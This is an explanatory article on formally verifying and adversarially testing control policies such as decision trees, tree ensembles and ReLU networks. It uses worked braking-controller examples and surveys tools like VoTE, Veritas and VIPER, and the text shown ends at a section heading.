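# Formal verification and adversarial testing of neural network control policies

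## Control policies, unsafe inputs and the answers a check can give

A control policy, or controller, is a function that takes the observed state of a system and returns an action. Examples include the software that decides when a car brakes and the switching rule in a thermostat. Engineers once wrote nearly all such functions by hand. Many now come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the policy to collect more of it. This usually produces a policy that does well on average, but such a policy may still do something dangerous. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in the field. They could not prove that any of the trees with close to the maximum reward were safe for the full 200 steps, and they could prove one of them safe for only the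 first 27.

Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a stated range makes a policy act unsafely, while adversarial testing searches for an input that does. Both need a description of the policy and a precise statement of what counts as unsafe. Many checks also need a description of the system under control, which engineers call the plant.

The policy and the plant form a loop. At step t, the policy π reads the state s_t and returns the action π(s_t). The plant then moves to a new state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, π(s_t)), which the policy reads at the next step. If the plant is partly unpredictable (for example, another driver may or may not pull out), f gives a set of possible next states instead of a single one.

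### How a tree and a network turn a state into an action

A decision tree starts at its root and compares one state variable with a constant. The outcome selects a branch, the branch leads to another comparison, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the action. Take a small example, the braking tree. Its inputs are the gap d to the obstacle ahead, from 0 to 100 m, and the car's speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s:

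- if d is at most 30, brake;
- otherwise, if v is at most 25, coast;
- otherwise, brake.

Each comparison involves a single variable, so it cuts the plane of gaps and speeds along a line parallel to an axis. The tree's three leaves give three rectangles, and the action is the same everywhere inside a rectangle. With more state variables the rectangles become boxes, but a tree with L leaves still gives only L boxes.

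The specification requires this tree to brake whenever the gap d is at most 40 m and the speed v is at least 20 m/s. At a gap of 35 m and a speed of 22 m/s, the tree coasts. That state is an unsafe input, meaning an input in the checked domain for which the policy's action violates the specification.

Real controllers of this form exist. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) presents a cruise-control policy first as a lookup table and then as the equivalent tree. In *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a leaf holds a set of permitted actions instead of just one. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues combine many trees in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*. Each leaf holds a value for every action, and the policy sums these values across the trees and takes the applicable action with the highest total.

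A neural network computes its action by arithmetic. In the most common design each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through the function max(0, z), known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU. The neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. The second running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

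h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

We can think of y as a motor command. The specification is an upper limit on y. The neurons switch on the two diagonals of the input square, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, which cut it into four triangles.

| Triangle | h1 | h2 | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, along the side x1 = 1 | on | on | 2·x1 |
| Top, along the side x2 = 1 | on | off | x1 + x2 |
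| Bottom, along the side x2 = −1 | off | on | x1 − x2 |
| Left, along the side x1 = −1 | off | off | 0 |

Within each triangle, the output is a linear formula. The largest value of y over all the triangles is 2, which it reaches along the whole side x1 = 1. So a limit of 3 holds, but a limit of 1.5 fails because the input (1, 0) gives 2.

The same holds for ReLU networks of any size. Each on/off pattern of the neurons fixes one linear formula, and the inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides. In deeper layers the switching lines bend wherever they cross the line of an earlier neuron, but each stretch between bends is straight. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys how this structure lets researchers apply linear and mixed-integer programming, both old and well-developed branches of optimisation, directly to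 networks.

Networks are harder to check than trees mostly because they have so many regions. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all choices of weights, a region has on average at most twice as many faces as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. A typical region is therefore fairly simple, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the size of the network. There is also no list of them to start from, because they are implicit in the network's weights, whereas a tree's boxes can be read directly from its tests.

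### One decision or a whole run

An open-loop check examines the policy alone, one decision at a time. The check of the braking tree at 35 m and 22 m/s was open-loop because it used no information about how cars move. A closed-loop check examines the policy and plant together over many decisions. Control engineers also use "open loop" in a different sense, for a controller that uses no feedback, such as a cruise control that holds the accelerator in one position regardless of the slope.

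Most standard tools are open-loop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an annual contest in which each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. One entrant, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, also handles closed-loop problems, such as whether a network driving a car keeps a safe distance over some period.

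Closed-loop checks take more computation. According to Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, checking t consecutive decisions of a network with n neurons is roughly like checking one network with t·n neurons, so the worst case rises from 2^n cases to 2^(t·n). The two-neuron network above has at most 4 on/off patterns for one decision, but up to 2^20, about a million, for ten decisions in a row. Each action changes the state the policy receives next, so the ten decisions can't be checked as ten separate small problems.

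### Writing the specification

The simplest specification is a rule on single decisions. Landers and Doryab give its general form: for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the braking tree, X is the set of states with d at most 40 and v at least 20, and Y contains only "brake". For the network, X is the whole square and Y is every output up to the limit.

In the competition's file format, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, a specification describes the counterexamples rather than the property itself. Here, a counterexample has x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 and y above the limit. If a tool shows that nothing fits this description, the property holds. "Unsatisfiable" is therefore the good result, which confuses many people at first.

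Another kind of specification bounds the effect of a perturbation. It takes a reference input x0, allows any input within a distance ε of it, and requires the action to stay the same or nearly the same. It is usually meant to guard against sensor error, and it doesn't specify which action is right. A policy with more than one action can't satisfy the strict version, which allows no change, everywhere, because it has to switch somewhere. For example, at 31 m and 10 m/s the braking tree coasts, but a reading 2 m too short makes it brake. Engineers therefore check the strict version around chosen states. Where the output is a number, they can instead limit the size of the change. The two-neuron network does well by that measure, since shifting each input by at most ε changes y by at most 2ε anywhere in the square.

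Neither kind of rule mentions time. A specification over runs does. König and colleagues use two, for a set of start states S0 and a horizon of n steps:

- for every s0 in S0 and every t ≤ n, the state s_t lies in the safe set;
- for every s0 in S0 there is some t ≤ n at which s_t lies in the goal set.

A reach-avoid property requires that every run reaches the goal and never enters the unsafe set. More complex requirements can be written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at some point. Signal temporal logic, a variant that works on measured quantities and time intervals,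 gives a margin as well as a yes or no. If the rule is that the gap must stay above 5 m for the next ten seconds, a run whose smallest gap in that time is 7 m satisfies it by a margin of 2 m.

### Bad actions and bad outcomes

A rule on single decisions can be a poor guide to safety over the whole run, as the braking tree shows. Suppose the obstacle stands still, the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second, coasting leaves the speed unchanged, and the policy decides every half second. At 22 m/s, the car then needs 22²/(2·6), or about 40.3 m, to stop.

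At a gap of 46 m, the tree coasts, which the specification allows because it only applies from 40 m down. Half a second later the gap is 35 m, and the tree coasts again. This violates the specification, but the car could no longer have stopped in time, and braking here would still have meant hitting the obstacle at 8 m/s. The tree brakes at 24 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s. The crash became inevitable when the tree coasted at 46 m, as the specification allowed, and the later violation only increased the impact speed.

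*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as a decision that a policy takes in a safe state and that can lead to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some policy, starting there, is certain to avoid failure, and unsafe if no policy is. An unsafe state is not the same as an unsafe input. At 24 m the tree does what the specification asks, but the state is still unsafe. In the example, coasting at 46 m is a fault, but coasting at 35 m isn't.

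It is easy to place a fault at the wrong point in a run. If a policy accelerates towards a wall, then every earlier state of that run is also one from which the policy fails although it could have avoided failing. In the example of Jain and colleagues, these states include the corner the car turned 27 steps earlier, even though turning it was not a mistake. Looking only at the end of the run places the fault too late, when the policy can no longer recover. König and colleagues, who retrain trees on the failures that their verifier finds, therefore trace the run back from the violation before restarting training, by 10 steps for the pole and by up to 200 for a car that has to climb out of a valley.

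Finding faults requires knowing which states are safe. For systems with finitely many states, *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) adapts a direct method from game theory. The method marks the failed states as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, until nothing changes. Its running time is linear in the size of the transition system, but there are usually far too many unsafe states to work through. The paper's own algorithm starts from a given policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes the policy's decisions only where it runs into an unsafe state.

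Cascioli and colleagues show that if every start state is safe, a policy is safe exactly when it has no faults. The condition is needed because a run that starts in a lost position can fail without any fault. The word "certain" in the definition is also very strict. In their example, someone crossing a road might be hit by a meteorite, so on a literal reading no policy that crosses roads is safe. For such cases they suggest a less strict version, in which a fault is a decision after which the probability of failure can no longer be kept below a chosen bound. Extending fault analysis and verification to this version is still an open problem.

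### Four questions about the unsafe inputs

People who ask whether a policy is safe may want to know quite different things, and no single method answers all of them.

A single example is enough to show that an unsafe input exists, and falsification, the deliberate search for such a counterexample, is often the easiest way to find one. Showing that no unsafe input exists requires a proof. For a neural network, this usually means computing guaranteed bounds on its output and, where the bounds are too loose, splitting the problem into cases.

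To identify all unsafe inputs, a check must describe the set of them exactly. For a decision tree, it can do this by comparing each leaf's box with the specification. For a network, it must work through the linear regions, which is possible only when there aren't too many. Kaulen and colleagues describe NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University whose exact mode can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs for a network.

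The violation rate is the share of the domain made up of unsafe inputs. It can be calculated by measuring the volume of the exact unsafe set, or estimated by uniform random sampling. The braking tree's unsafe inputs form a rectangle 10 m by 5 m/s in a domain of 100 m by 30 m/s, so its violation rate is one sixtieth. Unsafe inputs can exist even when the violation rate is zero. If the network's specification were that y stay strictly below 2, every point on the side x1 = 1 would violate it, but the rate would be zero because a side has no area.

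The probability of meeting unsafe inputs in use depends on which states actually occur, so it can't be worked out from the policy and the specification alone. A gap of 35 m at 22 m/s is about 1.6 seconds of driving, which is not unusual on a motorway, so a car could spend much of a journey inside a rectangle that covers under 2% of the domain. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats estimating the probability of failure, using a probabilistic model of the disturbances, as a separate task from falsification and from finding the single most likely failure. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups failure-probability estimation with falsification as sampling methods and separately covers formal reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach.

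### What "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown" mean

A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" when a violation exists in the model it checks. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "safe" or "unsafe". Soundness is defined relative to the model because even a correct proof does not show that the real system is safe if the plant model or the specification is wrong.

| Method | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | "Unknown" |
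| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound and complete verifier | A proof | A counterexample | Time or memory ran out |
| Sound but incomplete verifier | A proof | A counterexample, if it can produce one | The bounds were too loose, or time ran out |
| Falsification | Never an answer | A counterexample | The search found nothing |

The network with a limit of 3 shows how a sound method can fail to settle an easy case. Each hidden neuron can reach 2, so a quick calculation that treats them as independent gives an upper bound of 4 on y. This bound is correct but loose, because h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), where h2 is 0. The quick method has produced an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and some impossible ones. Part of that set lies above 3, so the method can't report "safe". It shouldn't report "unsafe" either, because no input produces an output above 3.

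Some tools report "unsafe" in that situation, so it's worth checking what the word means in a given tool. König and colleagues state that their "safe" verdict is always a proof, but their "unsafe" verdict may be wrong, because the set that crossed the safety boundary may contain no state that the system can reach. Without a concrete run to confirm it, such a verdict amounts to "unknown".

Falsification has the opposite weakness, because a search that finds no unsafe input does not prove that none exists. The unsafe rectangle fills one sixtieth of the braking tree's domain, which is large by the standards of this field, yet a hundred inputs drawn uniformly at random from the domain all miss it about 19% of the time. A guided search does much better than random inputs, but it can still miss an unsafe region.

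In practice, tools combine the two. NNV, as entered in the 2025 competition, first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a quick counterexample, then tries a coarse over-approximation, then a finer one, and finally the exact analysis where possible. It stops when one of these steps gives an answer or time runs out. Under the scoring that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so an unsure tool usually does better to answer "unknown" than to guess. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the input, and the organisers run the network on it to check.

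## Listing every unsafe input of a decision tree

A decision tree takes the same action everywhere inside a leaf's box, so checking the tree means checking a finite list of boxes. It makes no difference whether an engineer wrote the tree by hand or a program trained it to imitate a neural network. For each action, the specification defines a forbidden set, the states in which the policy must not take that action. The procedure has four steps:

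1. Start at the root with a box that covers the whole checked domain.
2. At each test, cut the box in two and pass one part down each branch. For the test "d is at most 30", the "yes" part ends at 30 and the "no" part starts just above it.
3. At each leaf, intersect the box with the forbidden set of the leaf's action.
4. If the intersection isn't empty, add it to the list of unsafe boxes.

The braking tree from the previous section has three leaves. Its specification forbids coasting when the gap d is at most 40 m and the speed v is at least 20 m/s, and never forbids braking.

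| Leaf's box | Action | Unsafe part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d from 0 to 30, any v | Brake | None |
| d above 30, v from 0 to 25 | Coast | d above 30 and at most 40, v from 20 to 25 |
| d above 30, v above 25 | Brake | None |

The only unsafe box measures 10 m by 5 m/s, an area of 50. The specification requires braking on an area of 40 × 10 = 400, so the tree gets 12.5% of it wrong. If the sensors report only whole numbers, the box holds 10 × 6 = 60 states, which is 13.3% of the 451 whole-number states that require braking. The two percentages differ because end points add to the number of states but not to the area.

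The list is exact because every input either passes or fails each test, so it follows one path to one leaf. The leaves' boxes therefore cover the domain without overlapping, and an input is unsafe exactly when it lies in the unsafe part of its own leaf. The procedure is sound and complete in the sense defined earlier. It returns all the counterexamples instead of just one, and an empty list proves that the tree satisfies the specification.

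The scan is also fast. For a tree with L leaves and k state variables, and forbidden sets made up of c boxes in total, it needs at most about L·c·k interval comparisons. A tree with a million leaves, ten variables and ten forbidden boxes needs about a hundred million, which a laptop can do in a second or so.

### Repairing the tree

The unsafe box shows which thresholds to move. Suppose we raise the threshold on d from 30 to 40. The coasting leaf now starts just above 40 m, where the forbidden set ends, so the two no longer intersect. No other leaf coasts, so a second scan returns an empty list. However, the tree now also brakes at gaps between 30 and 40 m when the speed is below 20 m/s, an area of 200 where the specification allowed coasting.

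Lowering the threshold on v from 25 to 20 still leaves some unsafe inputs. A speed of exactly 20 m/s passes the test "v is at most 20", so the tree still coasts at 35 m and 20 m/s. The remaining unsafe inputs form a line segment, which has no area, so the violation rate is zero. On whole-number inputs, ten unsafe states remain. A scan must record whether each interval includes its end points, or it will miss errors like this one.

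The first repair makes the tree satisfy its specification. However, the car in the earlier example still crashes, at 8 m/s instead of 14 m/s, because the specification allows it to coast at 46 m and 22 m/s.

### The smallest change that flips the action

The same boxes give the exact size of the smallest adversarial change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, measure the distance from an input x to a leaf's box one variable at a time. If the box runs from l to r in some variable, the change needed in that variable is:

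- 0 if x is already between l and r;
- x − r if x is above r;
- l − x if x is below l.

If an adversary may change every variable by up to the same amount, the distance to the box is the largest of these numbers. The answer is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different action. Chen and colleagues show that the computation takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

At d = 32 m and v = 22 m/s, the original braking tree coasts. To reach a braking leaf, either d has to fall by 2 m or v has to rise by just over 3 m/s. The smallest change is therefore 2, but this compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units matters. As a share of each variable's range, these changes are 2% and 10%.

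In this example, the flip corrects the action, because the specification requires braking at 32 m and 22 m/s. The distance to a different action measures how stable a decision is, and a wrong decision can be very stable. To find how close a correct decision is to a wrong one, we can measure the distance to the unsafe boxes instead. At 28 m and 22 m/s the tree correctly brakes, but it coasts if the measured gap is just over 2 m too long.

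A decision tree can jump between very different actions at the boundary between two leaves, because nothing in its structure ties the action in one leaf to the action in the next. In a braking controller, for example, one leaf can hold zero force and its neighbour full braking. A ReLU network with a numerical output can't jump because its output is continuous, although a network that picks the highest-scoring of several actions can also switch abruptly. For a single tree, a program can list every jump by comparing the actions of all pairs of leaves whose boxes touch.

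### When the regions are not boxes

Some trees test weighted sums of variables. For example, a tree might brake if d is at most 1.5·v and coast otherwise. It then brakes whenever the car would cover the gap in 1.5 seconds or less. This test splits the domain along a sloping line, so the leaves are polytopes, and comparing intervals is no longer enough to tell whether a leaf overlaps a forbidden set.

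A linear program, which maximises a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, can check whether a leaf contains any unsafe states. Here it maximises d − 1.5·v over the states with d at most 40 and v at least 20, and the maximum is 10, at 40 m and 20 m/s. Since this is positive, the tree coasts in a state where it must brake. The whole unsafe set is a triangle with an area of about 33. Solvers handle linear programs with thousands of variables, so running one per leaf is practical. Computing the exact volume of the unsafe polytopes is much harder when there are many variables. The same method works for an ordinary tree with a sloping specification.

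Suppose the specification is nonlinear and requires the car to brake whenever its stopping distance, v²/12, is at least as long as the gap. The original tree's coasting leaf then contains an unsafe region with a curved edge and an area of about 63.5, which no finite list of boxes describes exactly. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers, can instead check the leaf's tests and the specification together. It can either return an unsafe state in that leaf, such as a gap of 35 m and a speed of 22 m/s, or prove that there is none. When the formulas are polynomials, the solver can in principle always reach an answer, but with sines or exponentials it may return "unknown".

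When the input domain is finite, the size of a box is the number of possible states in it. If every combination of whole numbers is possible, this is a simple product, like the 10 × 6 above. Often some combinations are impossible. For example, a lift can't be on two floors at once, so if a policy reads one yes-or-no variable per floor, most of the combinations in its boxes never occur. A model counter leaves these out by counting only the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, in this case "the state is possible and the action is forbidden". Another option is a decision diagram, which is like a tree except that identical subtrees are stored only once. A program can count the states below each node once and reuse the result for every path that leads to it.

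### Why many trees are harder than one

A single tree tends to fit its training data too closely, so many applications use an ensemble, such as a random forest or a gradient boosting machine. A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained on random subsets of the data. In a gradient boosting machine, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. An input to an ensemble reaches one leaf in each tree, and the output depends on all of those leaves. The output is therefore constant on each intersection of boxes, one from each tree.

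With 100 trees of 8 leaves each, there are 8^100 ways to choose one leaf from each tree, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of these combinations match no input because their conditions contradict each other, such as requiring a gap to be both below 30 m and above 40 m. A method has to rule these out without trying every combination.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that even deciding whether an ensemble's output is ever positive is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into an ensemble. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that all N clauses, such as "A or not B or C", hold.

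Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. The clause is false on exactly one path through the tree, and that path ends in a leaf with the value −N. The other leaves have the value 1. If every clause holds, the total is N. If any clause fails, the total is at most (N − 1) − N = −1. The ensemble can therefore produce a positive output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast checker for all ensembles would also solve all such puzzles quickly. The trees in this proof have only four leaves each, so the problem remains hard even when the trees are small.

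Checking a tree ensemble exactly is more practical when it has few state variables. For example, suppose an ensemble of 100 trees contains at most 700 thresholds. With two state variables, the thresholds divide the plane into at most 351 × 351 cells, or about 123,000, and a program can check every one. With 20 variables, the same 700 thresholds can produce about 10^31 cells. Chen and colleagues prove that for m trees with n leaves each and k variables, exact checking takes time at most proportional to the smaller of n^m and (2mn)^k. Many control policies read only a handful of variables, so they are much easier to check than an image classifier with hundreds of pixels.

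For larger cases, Kantchelian and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each test has one such variable for its outcome, and other variables mark which leaf is active in each tree. Constraints keep the tests consistent (if d is below 30, it is also below 40) and require the ensemble's output to change. The solver then looks for the smallest change to the input that meets these constraints. On images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, this method found the smallest changes for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 4. The tree ensembles were the easiest to fool of all the models tested.

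The same study trained a more robust model on over 11 million adversarial images. The solver had not finished processing this model after a day. The model resisted changes to a few pixels much better, but small changes spread over many pixels fooled it more easily than before. Since robust training can also make a model harder to verify, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) recommends considering verification time when choosing a training method.

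### Discarding combinations early

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that extends the leaf-by-leaf scan to ensembles. VoTE follows the first tree down to a leaf, keeps that leaf's box, and continues through the second tree inside that box. When a test leaves an empty box, VoTE skips that branch and every combination of leaves that would follow from it. After the last tree, it checks the remaining box and its total output against the property. At each test, it tries the smaller part of the box first, because small parts tend to become empty sooner. On digit images, this made VoTE up to 12 times faster than using a fixed order.

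Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on ensembles that predict from six input variables whether two vehicles will collide. For each of 3,000 test cases, they checked whether the prediction stayed the same when every input could change by up to 0.05. Most inputs were scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Ensemble | Training data | Accuracy | Cases with a stable prediction | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
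| Gradient boosting, 20 trees, depth 5 | Original | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 second |
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | Original | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | With added noise | 93.7% | 32.7% | 14.8 hours |

The most accurate random forest predicted 94.5% of the test cases correctly, but its prediction was stable in fewer than a third of them. Adding noise to the training data helped only a little here and made verification about 21 times slower, probably because the new trees had more full-length branches. When the inputs are the 784 pixels of a digit image, different trees rarely test the same variable, so few combinations are empty. Listing all the boxes worked for four trees of depth 10, but with five trees Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run after 72 hours.

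If the aim is a proof rather than a complete list, bounds can rule out many combinations at once. For example, a policy might add up the votes for coasting held in the leaves of three small trees, then coast if the total is positive and brake otherwise.

| Tree | Votes for coasting |
| --- | --- |
| A | −4 if d is at most 30, otherwise +1 |
| B | +1 if v is at most 25, otherwise −3 |
| C | +2 if d is at most 25, −3 if d is above 25 and at most 40, +1 if d is above 40 |

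Together the trees act exactly like the repaired braking tree. The first step in trying to prove that they never coast when d is at most 40 and v is at least 20 is to add up the highest vote each tree can give in that region, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Because this bound is positive, it neither proves nor disproves the claim. The bound is too loose because A gives +1 only when d is above 30 and C gives +2 only when d is at most 25, so no input can receive both votes.

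Splitting the region on tree A gives two cases. If d is at most 30, the total is at most −4 + 1 + 2 = −1. If d is above 30, C can only give −3, so the total is at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Both bounds are negative, which completes the proof without listing the six boxes in the region. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version of VoTE that works this way, computing bounds first and splitting on another tree only when the bounds are inconclusive.

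Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging trees in groups. Their method relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a common region. Sloping shapes lack this property, since three long strips can cross in pairs without meeting at one point. On a digit classifier with 200 trees, the method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the mixed-integer program. The faster method guarantees a lower limit on the smallest adversarial change but does not always give its exact size.

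### The Veritas search

Merging whole groups of trees soon takes a lot of computation, much of which doesn't improve the bound. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) addresses this with Veritas, a tool that adds one leaf at a time, always to the partial combination with the highest score. The score is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far plus, for each remaining tree, the highest value among the leaves whose boxes overlap all the chosen ones. It is never lower than the best total that combination can reach. So when the highest-scoring combination has a leaf from every tree, no other combination can beat it, and Veritas has found the exact maximum.

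If the search is interrupted, the highest score on the list of unfinished combinations is still a guaranteed upper bound on the output. To get a lower bound, Veritas also runs a version of the search that gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees. This version reaches complete combinations sooner, although they may not be the best ones, and each gives a real input with a known output. In the coasting example, an upper bound of zero or less would prove safety, and a complete combination with a positive total would be a counterexample.

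Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the method of Chen and colleagues on thousands of random problems, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8 and a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as the other method. It also reached the other method's best bound faster in 98% of cases on three of the four datasets and in 90% on the fourth. When Veritas ran out of time, the gap left between its bounds tended to grow with the number and depth of the trees.

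In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use Veritas to check whether an ensemble policy can choose a particular action in a given region. Veritas maximises that action's total minus the highest total among the other actions. If the result is positive, the policy can choose the action.

Veritas accepts only box-shaped regions. For a rule such as "d is at most 2·v" on whole-number inputs, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues add one extra tree for each combination of d and v that breaks the rule. Each extra tree subtracts a penalty from the action's total, large enough that the action can't be chosen for that combination. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the rule, so the method suits rules with only a few variables. In their experiments, Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, matched Veritas's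 speed only on the smallest versions of a block-stacking problem. In all other cases, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as both Gurobi and the SMT solver Z3.

### Measuring violations and finding glitches

Finding one violation in a tree ensemble is easier than measuring how common violations are. According to *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), no earlier method could measure how often an ensemble violates a fairness or robustness property. The paper introduces one, BoxQTE, which relies on an ensemble having only finitely many boxes. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) takes a symbolic approach to measuring a related property, sensitivity, which is whether changes to a few chosen inputs can alter the decision.

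Adding trees together also creates a kind of error that a check on single decisions may miss. When thresholds from different trees lie close together, they can leave a very thin box whose total differs from those of the boxes on either side. A policy might brake at 35.0 m, coast at 35.1 m and brake again at 35.2 m. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use the term "glitch" for an output that jumps away and then back as one variable rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The braking tree has no glitches because its action switches at most once along either variable.

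Looking for glitches, where a model's answer changes and then immediately changes back, avoids many of the false alarms that a search for any sudden change produces. In one published classifier, a standard tool found 258 places where a small change to a test input altered the answer. In 35 of these, the nearby training data contained both answers, so a boundary was expected. In 137, nothing in the nearby data justified one, and in the other 86 there was too little data to tell. A glitch is more suspicious than an ordinary boundary because there is rarely a good reason for such a reversal. Chandra and colleagues found one in a model they had trained to predict breast cancer, where a slight increase in a measure of cell deformity made the predicted risk drop sharply and then rise again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

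Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues built a tool, Vikriti, that still handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within a time limit of about an hour and a half. It found glitches in almost every published model they examined.

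## Checking a decision tree over whole runs

The repaired braking tree satisfies its specification everywhere, yet the car still hits the obstacle. To rule out crashes, a check must follow the tree and the plant together over many decisions. Most trees that researchers have checked this way were trained to imitate a neural network, because training a good tree directly by reinforcement learning is hard.

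### Training a tree to imitate a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present a widely used method called VIPER. It starts with a trained network and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
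2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, then draw a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a mistake is expensive.
4. Train a new tree on this set with a standard algorithm.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. It runs the tree in step 1 because a tree's small mistakes soon lead to states the network never visits. Without examples from those states, the tree would not learn to recover.

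The weight of a state s in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward from following the network, and Q(s, a) is the total from taking action a once and following the network afterwards. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. If that cost is 1 point in one state and 100 in another, VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often.

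Counting how often the tree disagrees with the network would be a poor substitute for checking whole runs. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, the best policy walks left along a corridor and steps down at the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy in only one state but gets no reward, while one that always goes right disagrees much more often but gets a reward almost as large at the other end.

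The weighting also makes the trees smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score on the Atari game Pong, while the same procedure without weights needed one with 7,967. On the cart-pole task, a tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward of 200. A method that trained trees directly reached only 104 after 200,000 practice runs.

### A counterexample in Pong

Bastani and colleagues first checked a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the policy moves a paddle along the bottom. A game can go on for ever, but they needed to check only a limited number of steps. The box is 20 units high, and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the policy never loses.

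Within each region of the state space, the ball and the paddle move according to linear formulas. The claim about 40 steps therefore becomes a combination of linear inequalities, and the SMT solver Z3 can search for a game that violates it.

The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a game it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test at the root of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the plant instead of the policy. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took about 5 seconds.

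The original network did not lose the game that Z3 had found, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether it would lose others. The tree and the network are different functions, so a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network, even if their scores match closely.

A tree can also avoid a failure of the network it imitates. Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate a network that drove a small robot into a wall. At the last step the ensembles turned the robot away, which the researchers attributed to coincidence. Because a tree and its network can behave differently, an engineer who wants to rely on a proof about the tree has to deploy the tree itself.

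### What the other early checks covered

For the Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the game moves, so they could check only single decisions. They took five random states and computed how far the inputs could change before the 769-node tree changed its action. This took under 2.9 seconds per state. For the same check on a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. That network was trained on the same few measurements as the tree and was separate from the tree's teacher, which played from screen images.

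For cart-pole, Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that a three-node tree keeps the pole up while moving the cart to the right. The proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion that is accurate only when the pole is nearly upright.

Bastani and colleagues also asked whether the pole settles at the upright position. Neither the network nor its tree achieved this, despite perfect scores, because the reward only required that the pole not fall too far. They then trained a tree to imitate a classical controller designed for stability, and proved that this tree is stable in a small region around upright, again for an approximation of the plant.

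### Moving a set of states through the loop

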